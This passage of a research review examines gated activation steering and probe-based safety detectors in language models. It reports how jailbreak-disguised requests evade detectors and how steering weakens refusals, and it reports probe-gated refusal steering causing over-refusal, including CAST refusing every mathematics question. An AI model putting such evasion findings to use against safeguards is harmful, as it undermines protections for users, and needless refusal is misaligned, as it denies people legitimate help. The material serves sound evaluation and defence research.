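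Gated steering also needs to be compared with a control that steers equally often but at random, because steering fewer outputs reduces the damage from a harmful vector however the outputs are chosen. In the error identity, a random gate's error recall equals its false-alarm rate, so a random gate that steers a tenth of all outputs produces a tenth of the effect of constant steering, good or bad. *VERS* (2026) includes such a control for a method that steers reasoning models away from needless doubt. The method uses a probe to suspend steering where a useful check may be about to start, and the control suspends it about as often at random points. Most other studies of gated steering lack this comparison, so they cannot separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of steering less.

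### Wrong answers to exam questions

Steering has mostly failed to correct faulty reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, by Ming Liu, tested steering on 1,273 medical exam questions, of which Llama-3.1-8B answered about two-thirds correctly. Liu targeted "overthinking", in which the model usually gets a question right but reaches a wrong answer in one long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6 per cent accuracy. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7 per cent, so the signal was real but weak.

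Liu built steering vectors in five ways, including from average activations, the probe's weights and activations at the end of the prompt. None of 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength improved accuracy significantly, and nine more on a Qwen model also made no difference. One typical vector corrected 32.0 per cent of the wrong answers but spoiled 17.4 per cent of the right ones. Because there were nearly twice as many right answers as wrong ones, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Polat and colleagues found that, for the same reason, correction made the strongest models in their chemistry tests slightly worse on physical constants, where they were already almost always right.

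Some answers in Liu's test would have changed even without steering, because the model picked its tokens partly at random. Its unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0 to 67.4 per cent between runs. The repair rate and the break rate therefore both include changes that steering did not cause.

Liu got better results by training a small neural network to compute a different correction for each activation instead of always adding the same vector. The network corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Its repair rate was about 33 per cent, hardly higher than the fixed vector's, so the improvement came from its lower break rate of about 12 per cent.

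Liu also tested gates on 300 questions, 60 per cent of which the model answered correctly without steering. At each token, a probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the gate steered when that estimate was low.

| Steering | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 39 | 63 | −8.0 |
| On when the estimate is below 0.5 | 37 | 46 | −3.0 |
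| On when below 0.5, using the probe's weights as the vector | 38 | 37 | +0.3 |
| On when the estimate is below 0.3 | 35 | 31 | +1.3 |
| Strength scaled by the estimate | 45 | 37 | +2.7 |

None of the gates produced a significant gain, and they were not very selective. Liu had trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, but the gate applied it to every token. The probe's estimate was below 0.5 on about 93 per cent of intermediate tokens, so a gate with that threshold steered nearly all of them. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.3, the gate steered 61 per cent of tokens. If the damage were proportional to the number of steered tokens, skipping tokens at random would have lowered the score by about 7.4 points at the 0.5 threshold and 4.9 at 0.3. The gates seem to have done less damage than that, but Liu didn't run this control, and with 300 questions the difference could partly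 be luck.

Other experiments have also found that steering can fail even when probes predict the outcome well. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles in which it searches for a way to reach a target number. By the end of the search, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet one of the best steering vectors improved 5 of 256 answers and worsened 4, and steering at more points mainly made more answers worse. The probes may be detecting a result that is too late to change, since the model has usually succeeded or failed by the end of a search. However, steering at earlier points did not consistently help either, and even vectors optimised to make the correct answer more likely did not help reliably.

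*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering seven models along the directions that probes used to detect false answers corrected none of those answers at any of six strengths. The steering changed only one layer at one token position, so a broader intervention might have corrected some.

Asking the model to revise its answer may not help either. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), revising the answers that a probe flagged cut accuracy by 3 per cent. Revising only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by just 1 per cent, which is the most a better detector could have achieved.

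### Resisting pressure from users

Tripathi and colleagues had far better results with their gates against false claims and user pressure. They asked two models a question about each of 200 patient records, then sent four increasingly insistent messages urging the model to accept a wrong answer. They ran each record with false claims, with social pressure and with both, for a total of 600 conversations per model. A conversation counted as a rescue if the steered model kept the correct answer for longer than the unsteered one, and as a harm if it switched to the wrong answer sooner.

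| | MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues | 551 | 487 |
| Harms | 12 | 48 |
| AUROC of the false-claim detector | 0.744 | 0.807 |
| AUROC of the pressure detector | 0.942 | 0.841 |

Without steering, MedGemma gave in during 570 of the 600 conversations, and steering delayed or prevented nearly all of these failures. Delaying a failure by one message counts as a rescue, though, so the model may still have given in before the conversation ended.

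The rescues were much more common than one might expect from the detectors' AUROCs. One reason is that almost every conversation in this test needed an intervention. MedGemma's base rate of bad outcomes was 95 per cent, so the gated steering had few good outcomes to spoil. Tripathi and colleagues compared gated steering only with no steering. Constant steering might have rescued just as many conversations.

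The gate's selectivity matters more on ordinary questions, where the false-claim detector fired about 4 per cent of the time and the pressure detector about 2 per cent. The steered and unsteered answers were almost identical in overall meaning, with similarity scores above 0.99, but changing one digit in a blood test result would barely lower such a score. The break rate on ordinary questions therefore remains uncertain.

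As a harder test of the detectors, the researchers planted a wrong answer in 100 conversations and had the user, who was right, ask the model to check the record again and correct itself. MedGemma's false-claim detector responded with an average strength of 0.993, almost its maximum, although the user had made no false claim. It seems to have learned to recognise disagreement rather than falsehood. Gemma 3's detector averaged 0.512. Steering still rarely made the models reject correct information, which happened in only two of the 100 cases for MedGemma and none for Gemma 3. MedGemma's false-alarm rate near 100 per cent caused little visible harm here because the break rate was low.

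Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged all the responses. To check it, three experts compared steered and unsteered responses in 18 cases from three patient records, and its verdicts matched theirs every time. The agreement is reassuring, but these cases are a tiny part of the test. The judge also gave its highest confidence score in 94 per cent of them, so its confidence scores would not help find its mistakes.

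### Which behaviours steer well

The published counts give repair and break rates for several kinds of steering. The figures for Lee and colleagues come from running their refusal vector on every prompt to Hermes 2 Pro, and rest on the assumption that the vector never turned a refusal into an answer. If flagged outputs responded to steering like the rest, a gate would need the PPV in the last column to break even.

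| Source | Intervention | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Refusal vector | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Basu and colleagues | TSV, strength 1 | 6% | 8% | 55% |
| Basu and colleagues | TSV, strength 10 | 24% | 6% | 20% |
| Liu | Fixed vector | 32% | 17% | 35% |
| Liu | Trained network | 33% | 12% | 27% |

The refusal vector changes almost every reply, so separating harmful prompts from harmless ones depends entirely on the gate. The vectors for hazards and exam answers change fewer outputs, and the changes are often not improvements. The low break-even value for the strongest TSV does not account for benign messages, for which Basu and colleagues give no break rate.

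Refusing is also a simpler change than correcting an answer. The first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses, and a reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. Liu points out that an exam answer depends on many correct steps, which a single constant intervention is unlikely to produce. Resisting pressure is simpler too, because Tripathi and colleagues' models had usually already extracted the right answer from the patient record and only had to keep it.

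*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at adding knowledge or a complex identity. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly better than the 87.9 for a prompt. For imitating public figures, it scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for the prompt.

A probe's success does not show which of these situations applies, because a probe can use any pattern in the activations, including one that has no influence on the reply. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a more relevant test, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and checks whether the concept shows up in the predicted words. Continents scored high on this test, with a peak of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the intended continent by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts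 about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01.

Liu's overthinking signal did poorly on a similar test. The steering direction classified answers with at most 58.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.5 per cent for a trained probe, and the words most closely aligned with that direction made no sense together. The signal was present in the activations but had no clear link to the output.

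Liu suggests, as another explanation, that the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation needed to answer correctly. About 88 per cent of it lay along a direction that all types of wrong answer shared. Removing it from the activations cut accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect on average. By the same measure, only 0.1 per cent of a refusal direction overlapped with the shared one. But almost any unrelated direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap just as little, so the figure does not show that refusal is separate from the computations that ordinary prompts need. In Liu's test, the refusal vector raised refusals from 4 to only 9 out of 50 borderline prompts. This confirmed that the steering code worked, but the effect was much smaller than the one Lee and colleagues had found.

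Researchers have also looked for predictors of steering reliability in the examples they use to build a vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that steering is more reliable when the activations for wanted and unwanted behaviour are further apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the differences between individual pairs of examples should point the same way, since a single vector cannot represent differences that point in many directions. These measures take little compute, but they don't replace a direct measurement of the repair and break rates.

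Steering can sometimes improve factual answers. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), models that process images often miscounted objects, although a probe could recover the right number from their activations. Steering along the probe's direction improved accuracy on all four test sets, but beyond a certain strength it made the models worse than they were without steering. The researchers therefore used the probe to gate self-correction instead. Unlike a missing chain of reasoning, the correct count was already present in a form that steering could bring out.

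### Side effects on similar prompts

A gate's false alarms tend to come from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and steering may be unusually likely to spoil the replies to these prompts. To test such prompts, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected harmful requests that particular models had answered and generated 29 variations on each. Nineteen expressed the same harmful purpose in other words, five kept the request's structure but asked for something harmless, and five used its key words in a harmless context. A classifier then labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer. The table compares a refusal vector that is always on with CAST, which gates the vector.

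| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%): no steering / always on / gated | Similar harmless prompts answered (%): no steering / always on / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (3B) | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5 | 98.6 / 66.8 / 82.4 |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5 | 99.2 / 63.2 / 91.4 |
| Llama (8B) | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5 | 97.1 / 47.8 / 70.8 |
| Gemma (4B) | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5 | 98.8 / 28.4 / 76.8 |

Gating prevented much of the damage, but CAST still lowered the share of harmless requests that were answered by between 8 and 26 percentage points. In Lee and colleagues' tests with everyday instructions, the drop was never more than 7 points. The drop would be close to that lower figure for a service whose users rarely mention dangerous subjects, but it might be in the higher range for one used by security researchers or crime novelists.

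Standard ability tests did not detect this damage. With gated steering, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.07 points, while the share of prompts it answered in a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell by 26.3 points. Exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so the gate probably almost never fired on them. Llama refused more harmless prompts because of their structure, while Gemma refused more because of their vocabulary.

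Steering can also weaken behaviour that a developer wants to keep. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models toward answering harmless questions that the models had refused. They used five methods and gave each one examples of refusals to preserve. On the usual checks, fluency and exam scores hardly changed in most cases, and the models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests.

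Steering made the models less safe when responding to harmful requests disguised with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safeguards. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's safety score on these requests fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method. The other three models' scores fell by up to 0.18. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to rely more on information in the prompt. The models used relevant information better but were also more easily misled by irrelevant text.

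The jailbreak result probably occurs because disguising a harmful request moves its activations toward those of harmless requests, as Goyal and Daumé observed in the Qwen model. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region then affects the disguised ones too. Goyal and Daumé steered every input, but a gate might not prevent the problem. A detector that reads the same activations could mistake a disguised request for a harmless one that the model is about to refuse, and switch on the steering where it does the most harm.

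## How the choice of test cases distorts measured accuracy

A detector's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate depend on which inputs a developer tests, though not on how common target inputs are. A detector that easily separates blunt requests for bomb-making instructions from everyday questions may still miss disguised requests or flag harmless questions of a kind the test didn't include. Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias.

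### Spectrum bias in medicine

*Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) examines why doctors had welcomed many tests that later proved useless. One example is a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. Early research found raised levels in 35 of 36 patients with advanced bowel cancer and low levels in healthy people. Comparing plainly sick people with plainly healthy ones leaves out the difficult cases. Many patients with early cancer have normal levels, and some people with other illnesses have raised ones, so the test did much worse on the patients whom doctors were unsure about.

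Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, studied a dipstick test for urinary infections in 366 adults. The test detected 92 per cent of infections among patients whose symptoms strongly suggested one, but only 56 per cent among the rest. The false-alarm rate was also higher in the first group, at 58 per cent compared with 22 per cent.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) compared 184 studies in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. Studies that recruited known patients and a separate control group reported diagnostic odds ratios three times as high, on average, as studies of the people doctors would normally test. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that the test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one.

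The detector in the invented example has an error recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 291. Suppose the true ratio is a third of this. If lower error recall accounts for the whole difference, the detector catches 75 per cent of bad outputs, and the gate's net gain falls from 312 outputs per 100,000 to 162. If more false alarms account for it, their rate is 8.5 per cent, and the gate breaks 764 more outputs per 100,000 than it repairs.

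Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, point out that a test can truly perform differently in different groups, so not all variation of this kind is bias. The dipstick's 92 and 56 per cent may both be correct. Bias arises when someone applies a figure from one mix of patients to another, or when a study's design leaves out part of the population. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The Spectrum Effect in Tests for Risk Prediction, Screening, and Diagnosis*, advise doctors to check how closely a study's participants resemble their own patients.

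A developer can allow for true variation by measuring each group separately. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of good outputs and the detector flags a share $φ_k$ of them, the overall false-alarm rate is

$$φ = \sum_k w_k φ_k$$

This works only for groups that the developer has thought to test.

### CAST and mathematics questions

Lee and colleagues tested CAST with Alpaca's everyday instructions as the harmless prompts and found few wrong refusals. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on 100 questions each from two sets of mathematics problems, the competition-level MATH and the school-level GSM8K. With CAST, all three models scored zero on both sets. The table also shows results for AlphaSteer, the researchers' own method.

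| No steering / CAST / AlphaSteer (%) | MATH: correct | GSM8K: correct | XSTest: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 45 / 0 / 46 | 81 / 0 / 84 | 92.4 / 90.0 / 91.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 67 / 0 / 65 | 96 / 0 / 95 | 97.2 / 93.6 / 95.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 44 / 0 / 43 | 79 / 0 / 79 | 82.0 / 76.4 / 79.2 |

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Researchers often use it to check for needless refusals. CAST lowered the answer rate on these questions by less than 6 percentage points, so a developer who relied on XSTest would have missed the failure on mathematics.

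Sheng and colleagues explain the failure by plotting the gate's scores for Llama. Here the gate fires when similarity is low. Most harmful prompts score below the threshold and most ordinary harmless prompts score above it, but mathematics problems also score below it. The threshold search could not have avoided this if its harmless examples included too little mathematics.

A gate that fires on low similarity may be especially prone to this fault, because a prompt unlike anything in the training data could also have low similarity. A gate that fires on high similarity would not fire on such a prompt. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an absolute cosine below 0.048, the threshold for Hermes 2 Pro, more than 99 per cent of the time. Real activations are not random directions, so this calculation only illustrates the risk.

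Some of the damage may come from how Sheng and colleagues set up CAST. In their tests, CAST also did badly on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where judges preferred its answers to the reference answers only 25 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the unsteered models. This effect is much larger than the few extra refusals Lee and colleagues found on everyday instructions. But ALTSTEER's developers saw the same fault on mathematics, so the problem is probably not limited to one set-up.

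A topic that the test cases neglect can make a useful gate harmful, even if few outputs are on that topic. Suppose the invented gate flags every output on one topic and 3 per cent of other good outputs. If steering breaks a fifth of the good outputs that the gate flags, the gate does net harm once the topic makes up more than 1.6 per cent of good outputs. If steering breaks every good output on that topic, as CAST did with mathematics, and still breaks a fifth of the other good outputs flagged, the threshold falls to 0.3 per cent.

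### AlphaSteer's constraint on harmless activations

AlphaSteer has no threshold. Instead of adding a fixed vector when a gate fires, it computes the steering from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + λΔh$$

Here $λ$ is the strength and $Δ$ is a matrix, a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. Sheng and colleagues choose $Δ$ so that it turns harmless activations into almost nothing and harmful ones into a push toward refusal. They do this in two steps:

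1. They collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions along which these activations have almost no component. A matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along those directions, so $Ph$ is close to zero for a harmless prompt.
2. They take 2,000 harmful prompts and use linear regression to find a second matrix, $\tildeΔ$, that turns what remains of each activation into the refusal vector. The final matrix is $Δ = \tildeΔP$.

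In an invented example with two numbers per activation, harmless prompts might produce (4, 0) and (7, 0), while a harmful prompt produces (5, 2). $P$ discards the first number and keeps the second. This leaves 0 for the harmless prompts, so their activations receive no push, and 2 for the harmful prompt, which $\tildeΔ$ turns into a push toward refusal.

With AlphaSteer, the models' mathematics scores were either higher than without steering or at most two points lower. Qwen refused 97 per cent of jailbreak prompts with AlphaSteer and 67 per cent with CAST, while Gemma refused 98 and 73 per cent. The harmful training prompts did not include the types of jailbreak used in the test.

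The harmless training prompts included 900 problems from MATH's own training set. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95 to 91, and the other scores changed by no more than two points. They attribute the small changes to overlap between mathematics and the other harmless prompts. The directions those prompts used accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared length of an average mathematics activation, compared with 97 per cent when the training data included mathematics.

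The method still depends on the choice of harmless examples. When Sheng and colleagues used 3,000 of them instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 91 to 58 per cent, and its MATH score fell from 46 to 37. The result also depends on how many directions the developer treats as empty. Sheng and colleagues used the 60 per cent in which harmless activations varied least. Raising this to 99 per cent cut Llama's MATH score to 23, because many of the additional directions carried information used in answering harmless prompts.

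### Probes that learn words and phrasing

A probe can also score well by learning the differences between two datasets instead of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Alpaca and one collection of harmful questions. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were almost always right. The researchers then tested them on three other collections, two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench) and one harmless (Dolly). These are some of the results after training on harmful questions from BeaverTails:

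| Model whose activations the probe read | Correct on familiar collections | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

On the smaller Llama model, the probe was only about twice as likely to flag a HarmBench prompt as a harmless one from Dolly. On the larger model, it was slightly more likely to flag the harmless prompt. The hypothetical gate needs a likelihood ratio of at least 19.6 to do more good than harm, so a gate built on any of these probes would do badly if real traffic resembled the new collections.

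To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar datasets was between 84 and 100 per cent, and usually above 95. High accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't require understanding harm.

In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes flagged at most 17 per cent. The probes seem to have learned the typical phrasing of harmful test questions. They had also learned typical words, because they flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest. Tripathi and colleagues' false-claim detector had a similar fault, because it responded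 to users who correctly pointed out a mistake.

The replacement test is an imperfect measure of phrasing because the altered prompts can be ungrammatical or strange, and GPT-4o's rephrasing may have removed the strangeness along with the original structure. But the poor results on new collections do not depend on this test, and they appeared with probes on early, middle and late layers. Wang and colleagues tested only English prompts.

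When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5 per cent of each collection correctly. A better-trained probe might be able to use the same information. Wang and colleagues' probes did badly on XSTest, while CAST did well on it but failed on mathematics, so no single set of difficult harmless prompts is enough to test a detector.

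A natural remedy is to train probes on many kinds of harmless text. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that this nearly eliminated false alarms on unfamiliar prompts, but in November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. Better evidence for variety comes from AlphaSteer, which spoiled fewer harmless replies with a larger set of harmless examples, although that experiment did not test the variety of examples separately from their number.

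### Thresholds set in one language and used in another

Sometimes a detector still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in a new setting, but all its scores have shifted, so the old threshold no longer works. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* when they moved a detector between languages. They compared ten languages that are common on the web, including English and Chinese, with six that are rare there (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Without steering, three models refused an average of 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in the common languages but only 43.9 per cent in the rare ones.

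The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from prompts in the common languages and scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the languages tested, so the models' activations still contained information about harm. But harmful prompts in the rare languages had lower scores, and a threshold chosen for the common languages could miss them.

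Aziz and colleagues then built a gate around a small classifier that reads ten numbers derived from the activation. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the gate adds the harmfulness direction, which makes the model more likely to refuse. If not, the gate removes that direction from the activation. They calibrated one version only on the common languages and another with 32 additional harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. These are the average refusal rates over the six rare languages:

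| No steering / common languages only / with target-language examples (%) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 28.8 / 55.1 / 62.7 | 13.5 / 16.4 / 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 70.3 / 84.3 / 90.8 | 10.1 / 8.7 / 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.5 / 24.3 / 48.0 | 5.9 / 5.2 / 6.5 |

Calibration on the common languages was enough to improve Qwen and Gemma, but it made Llama less safe than it was without steering. This is probably because, when the classifier labels a harmful prompt harmless, the gate removes the direction that might have led the model to refuse. The error identity does not cover this case because it assumes that unflagged outputs stay the same. CAST does not steer the model on unflagged prompts, so a badly placed threshold could make CAST useless on harmful prompts but not less safe than the unsteered model.

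The 64 examples in the target language turned Llama's loss into a gain. Even with these examples, Qwen with the gate refused a fifth of harmless prompts. The classifier had missed most of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, so better calibration could help there. On Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the harmful prompts it still answered, but the steering did not make the model refuse them.

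The calibration examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably made the task easier. On two other collections, the best classifiers for Gemma averaged 93 and 90 per cent accuracy, with harmful and harmless prompts counting equally. Without examples from those collections, Llama's ten-number classifier reached only 65 and 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With one-shot calibration, it reached 77 and 71 per cent, so a few examples from the intended setting can help. However, a few dozen are not enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

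In this experiment, the AUROC showed that the detector could still work after recalibration. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of their probes might also recover with a different threshold. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to fully explain the low accuracy of the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, because at that threshold the probe flagged harmless Dolly prompts slightly more often than harmful HarmBench prompts.

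### Invented hazards and real messages

Basu and colleagues trained a probe to detect medical hazards, and it had an AUROC of 0.982, but most of the hazardous messages in the study came from a different source than most of the benign ones. A physician wrote half of the study's 400 messages, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

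| | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A detector that flagged every message written by a physician, regardless of its medical content, would catch 132 of the 144 hazards (a sensitivity of 92 per cent) and correctly pass 188 of the 256 benign messages (a specificity of 73 per cent). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.83. Invented messages may differ from real ones in length, spelling or the amount of medical detail, and a probe could detect any of these differences.

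The probe's AUROC of 0.982 is far above 0.83, so it must have picked up more than the source alone, and this calculation does not show that it used the source at all. The paper and its appendix give no AUROC for either source separately, but the overall figure limits what those values could be. There are 144 × 256, or 36,864, pairs of a hazardous and a benign message, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ordered about 664 of them wrongly. In two-thirds of all pairs, the hazardous message is invented and the benign one is real, so knowing the source would be enough to order them correctly.

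Even if all 664 ranking mistakes were among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both messages, the AUROC for those pairs would still be about 0.93, so the probe separated invented hazards from invented benign messages well. But if all the mistakes were among the 2,256 pairs of real messages, the AUROC for those pairs would be only about 0.71. If the overall AUROC were 0.968, the lower end of the study's confidence interval, the AUROC for real messages could be no better than chance. These limits assume that the published figure comes from one ranking of all 400 messages, but the researchers may have averaged several smaller rankings. The probe's 15 classification mistakes could also include all 12 real hazards.

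The appendix also reports an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing. Activations that early mainly reflect individual words, so vocabulary alone may be nearly enough to separate the two groups. The vocabulary could differ because hazardous messages mention alarming symptoms, because the physician wrote differently from the people who wrote the real messages, or both.

The language model's own performance varied between invented and real messages. Qwen recommended urgent action for 47 per cent of the invented hazards but only 3 of the 12 real ones. It raised false alarms on 32 per cent of the invented benign messages and 10 per cent of the real ones. Its overall false-alarm rate of 16 per cent averages these two rates, so it would change with the mix of invented and real messages.

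A gate in a clinic would read only real messages, so an AUROC for those messages alone would be more relevant than the overall figure. But with only 12 hazards, it would be very imprecise. A reliable estimate would require doctors to label many more real messages.

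## Whether the detector finds the cases that steering can help

Even on realistic test cases, a detector with high sensitivity may mainly flag requests that the model would have refused anyway. A developer who has measured detection and steering separately can predict what the gate will achieve by multiplying the two averages only if detection and benefit are unrelated.

Let $D$ be 1 if the detector flags a case and 0 if it does not. Let $B$ be the benefit of steering that case, which is 1 if steering would turn a bad output into a good one, −1 if it would do the reverse, and 0 if it would make no difference. A hard gate steers only flagged cases, so its average gain is the average of $D \cdot B$, written $E[D \cdot B]$. For any two such quantities,

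$$E[D \cdot B] = E[D] \cdot E[B] + \mathrm{Cov}(D, B)$$

Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, which is positive if the flags fall mostly on cases that steering helps and negative if they fall mostly on other cases.

### Blatant and subtle requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. The detector catches most of the blatant ones, which the model nearly always refuses, and misses most of the subtle ones, which the model usually answers.

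| Invented example | Blatant | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful replies without steering | 40 (5%) | 160 (80%) | 200 |
| Requests that the detector flags | 760 (95%) | 60 (30%) | 820 |
| Harmful replies among the flagged requests | 38 | 48 | 86 |

The detector's sensitivity is 82 per cent, but its error recall is only 43 per cent (86 of 200). The bottom row assumes that, within each group, the detector flags answered and refused requests equally often.

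If steering repairs half of the harmful replies and breaks nothing, steering all 1,000 requests would repair 100 replies, so $E[B]$ is 0.1. Multiplying by the sensitivity predicts 82 repairs, but gated steering makes 43 because the covariance is −0.039. Karne found that real safety monitors similarly had lower recall on the prompts that the model answered. This is probably because the wording that helps the detector recognize a harmful request also leads the model to refuse.

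Using error recall instead of sensitivity removes this mistake, but the repair rate can also differ between the two groups. Suppose steering repairs 90 per cent of the harmful replies to blatant requests and 40 per cent of those to subtle ones, so that the overall average is still 50 per cent. The gate then makes 53 repairs instead of 43. If the rates were 10 and 60 per cent, with the same average, it would make only 33. The error identity avoids this problem because its repair rate covers only flagged bad outputs.

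### Overdiagnosis

Cancer screening also tends to find the cases that gain least from treatment. A slow-growing tumour stays detectable without symptoms for longer than a fast one, so a test on any given day is more likely to catch it. Epidemiologists call this length bias. If both kinds arise equally often, but slow tumours stay detectable for four years and fast ones for one, a first screening finds four slow tumours for every fast one. Length bias leads to overdiagnosis, because the slowest tumours may never cause trouble.

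Japan's screening for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, shows how screening results can mislead. Kyoto began testing the urine of six-month-old babies in 1973, and the programme became national in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, describes a 1984 study that reported a rise in survival among Kyoto's patients from 17.1 to 72.2 per cent. But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, warns that finding these tumours makes survival look better than it is. Adding 198 babies with harmless tumours to every 100 earlier patients would produce the whole rise even if screening saved no lives.

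*Population Screening for Cancer in High-Income Settings* reports that small neuroblastomas became three to four times as common in areas with screening, while advanced disease stayed as common and deaths fell no faster than where screening was rare. In Osaka, deaths among children under five fell during the later years of screening, but *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* found that they were also lower after it stopped than before it began. *Secular Trends in Neuroblastoma Mortality* reports that other Japanese studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether screening worked. The government halted the programme in 2003, citing possible overdiagnosis and a lack of evidence that it reduced deaths.

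A developer who looks only at what happens after a flag can make the same mistake as the Kyoto study. In the invented example with a 50 per cent repair rate, the gate reduces harmful replies only from 200 to 157. It looks very effective because 95 per cent of flagged requests end in a safe reply, compared with 37 per cent of missed ones. However, 90 per cent of the flagged requests would have had a safe reply without the gate.

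The comparison with medicine has limits. Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours are detectable for longer, and a gate that reads each prompt only once has no such bias. Unnecessary treatment can also seriously harm a child, while steering toward refusal seldom worsens a reply that would have been a refusal anyway.

### Probe confidence and the effect of steering

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu) reports a correlation of −0.002 (p = 0.97) between a probe's confidence on a medical exam question and the effect of steering on that question. If the true correlation is zero, using this probe to choose which questions to steer is no better than choosing at random.

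The p-value implies a sample of perhaps a few hundred questions, so the true correlation could be around 0.1, positive or negative. Even a correlation that small could matter. One of Liu's vectors changed about 22 per cent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With that vector, a gate that flagged half of the questions and had a correlation of 0.1 with benefit would give accuracy about 2 percentage points higher than a random gate.

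A probe can predict which answers are wrong without predicting which ones steering can fix. When Liu withheld the 40 per cent of answers that a correctness probe scored lowest, accuracy on the rest was 72.3 per cent, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

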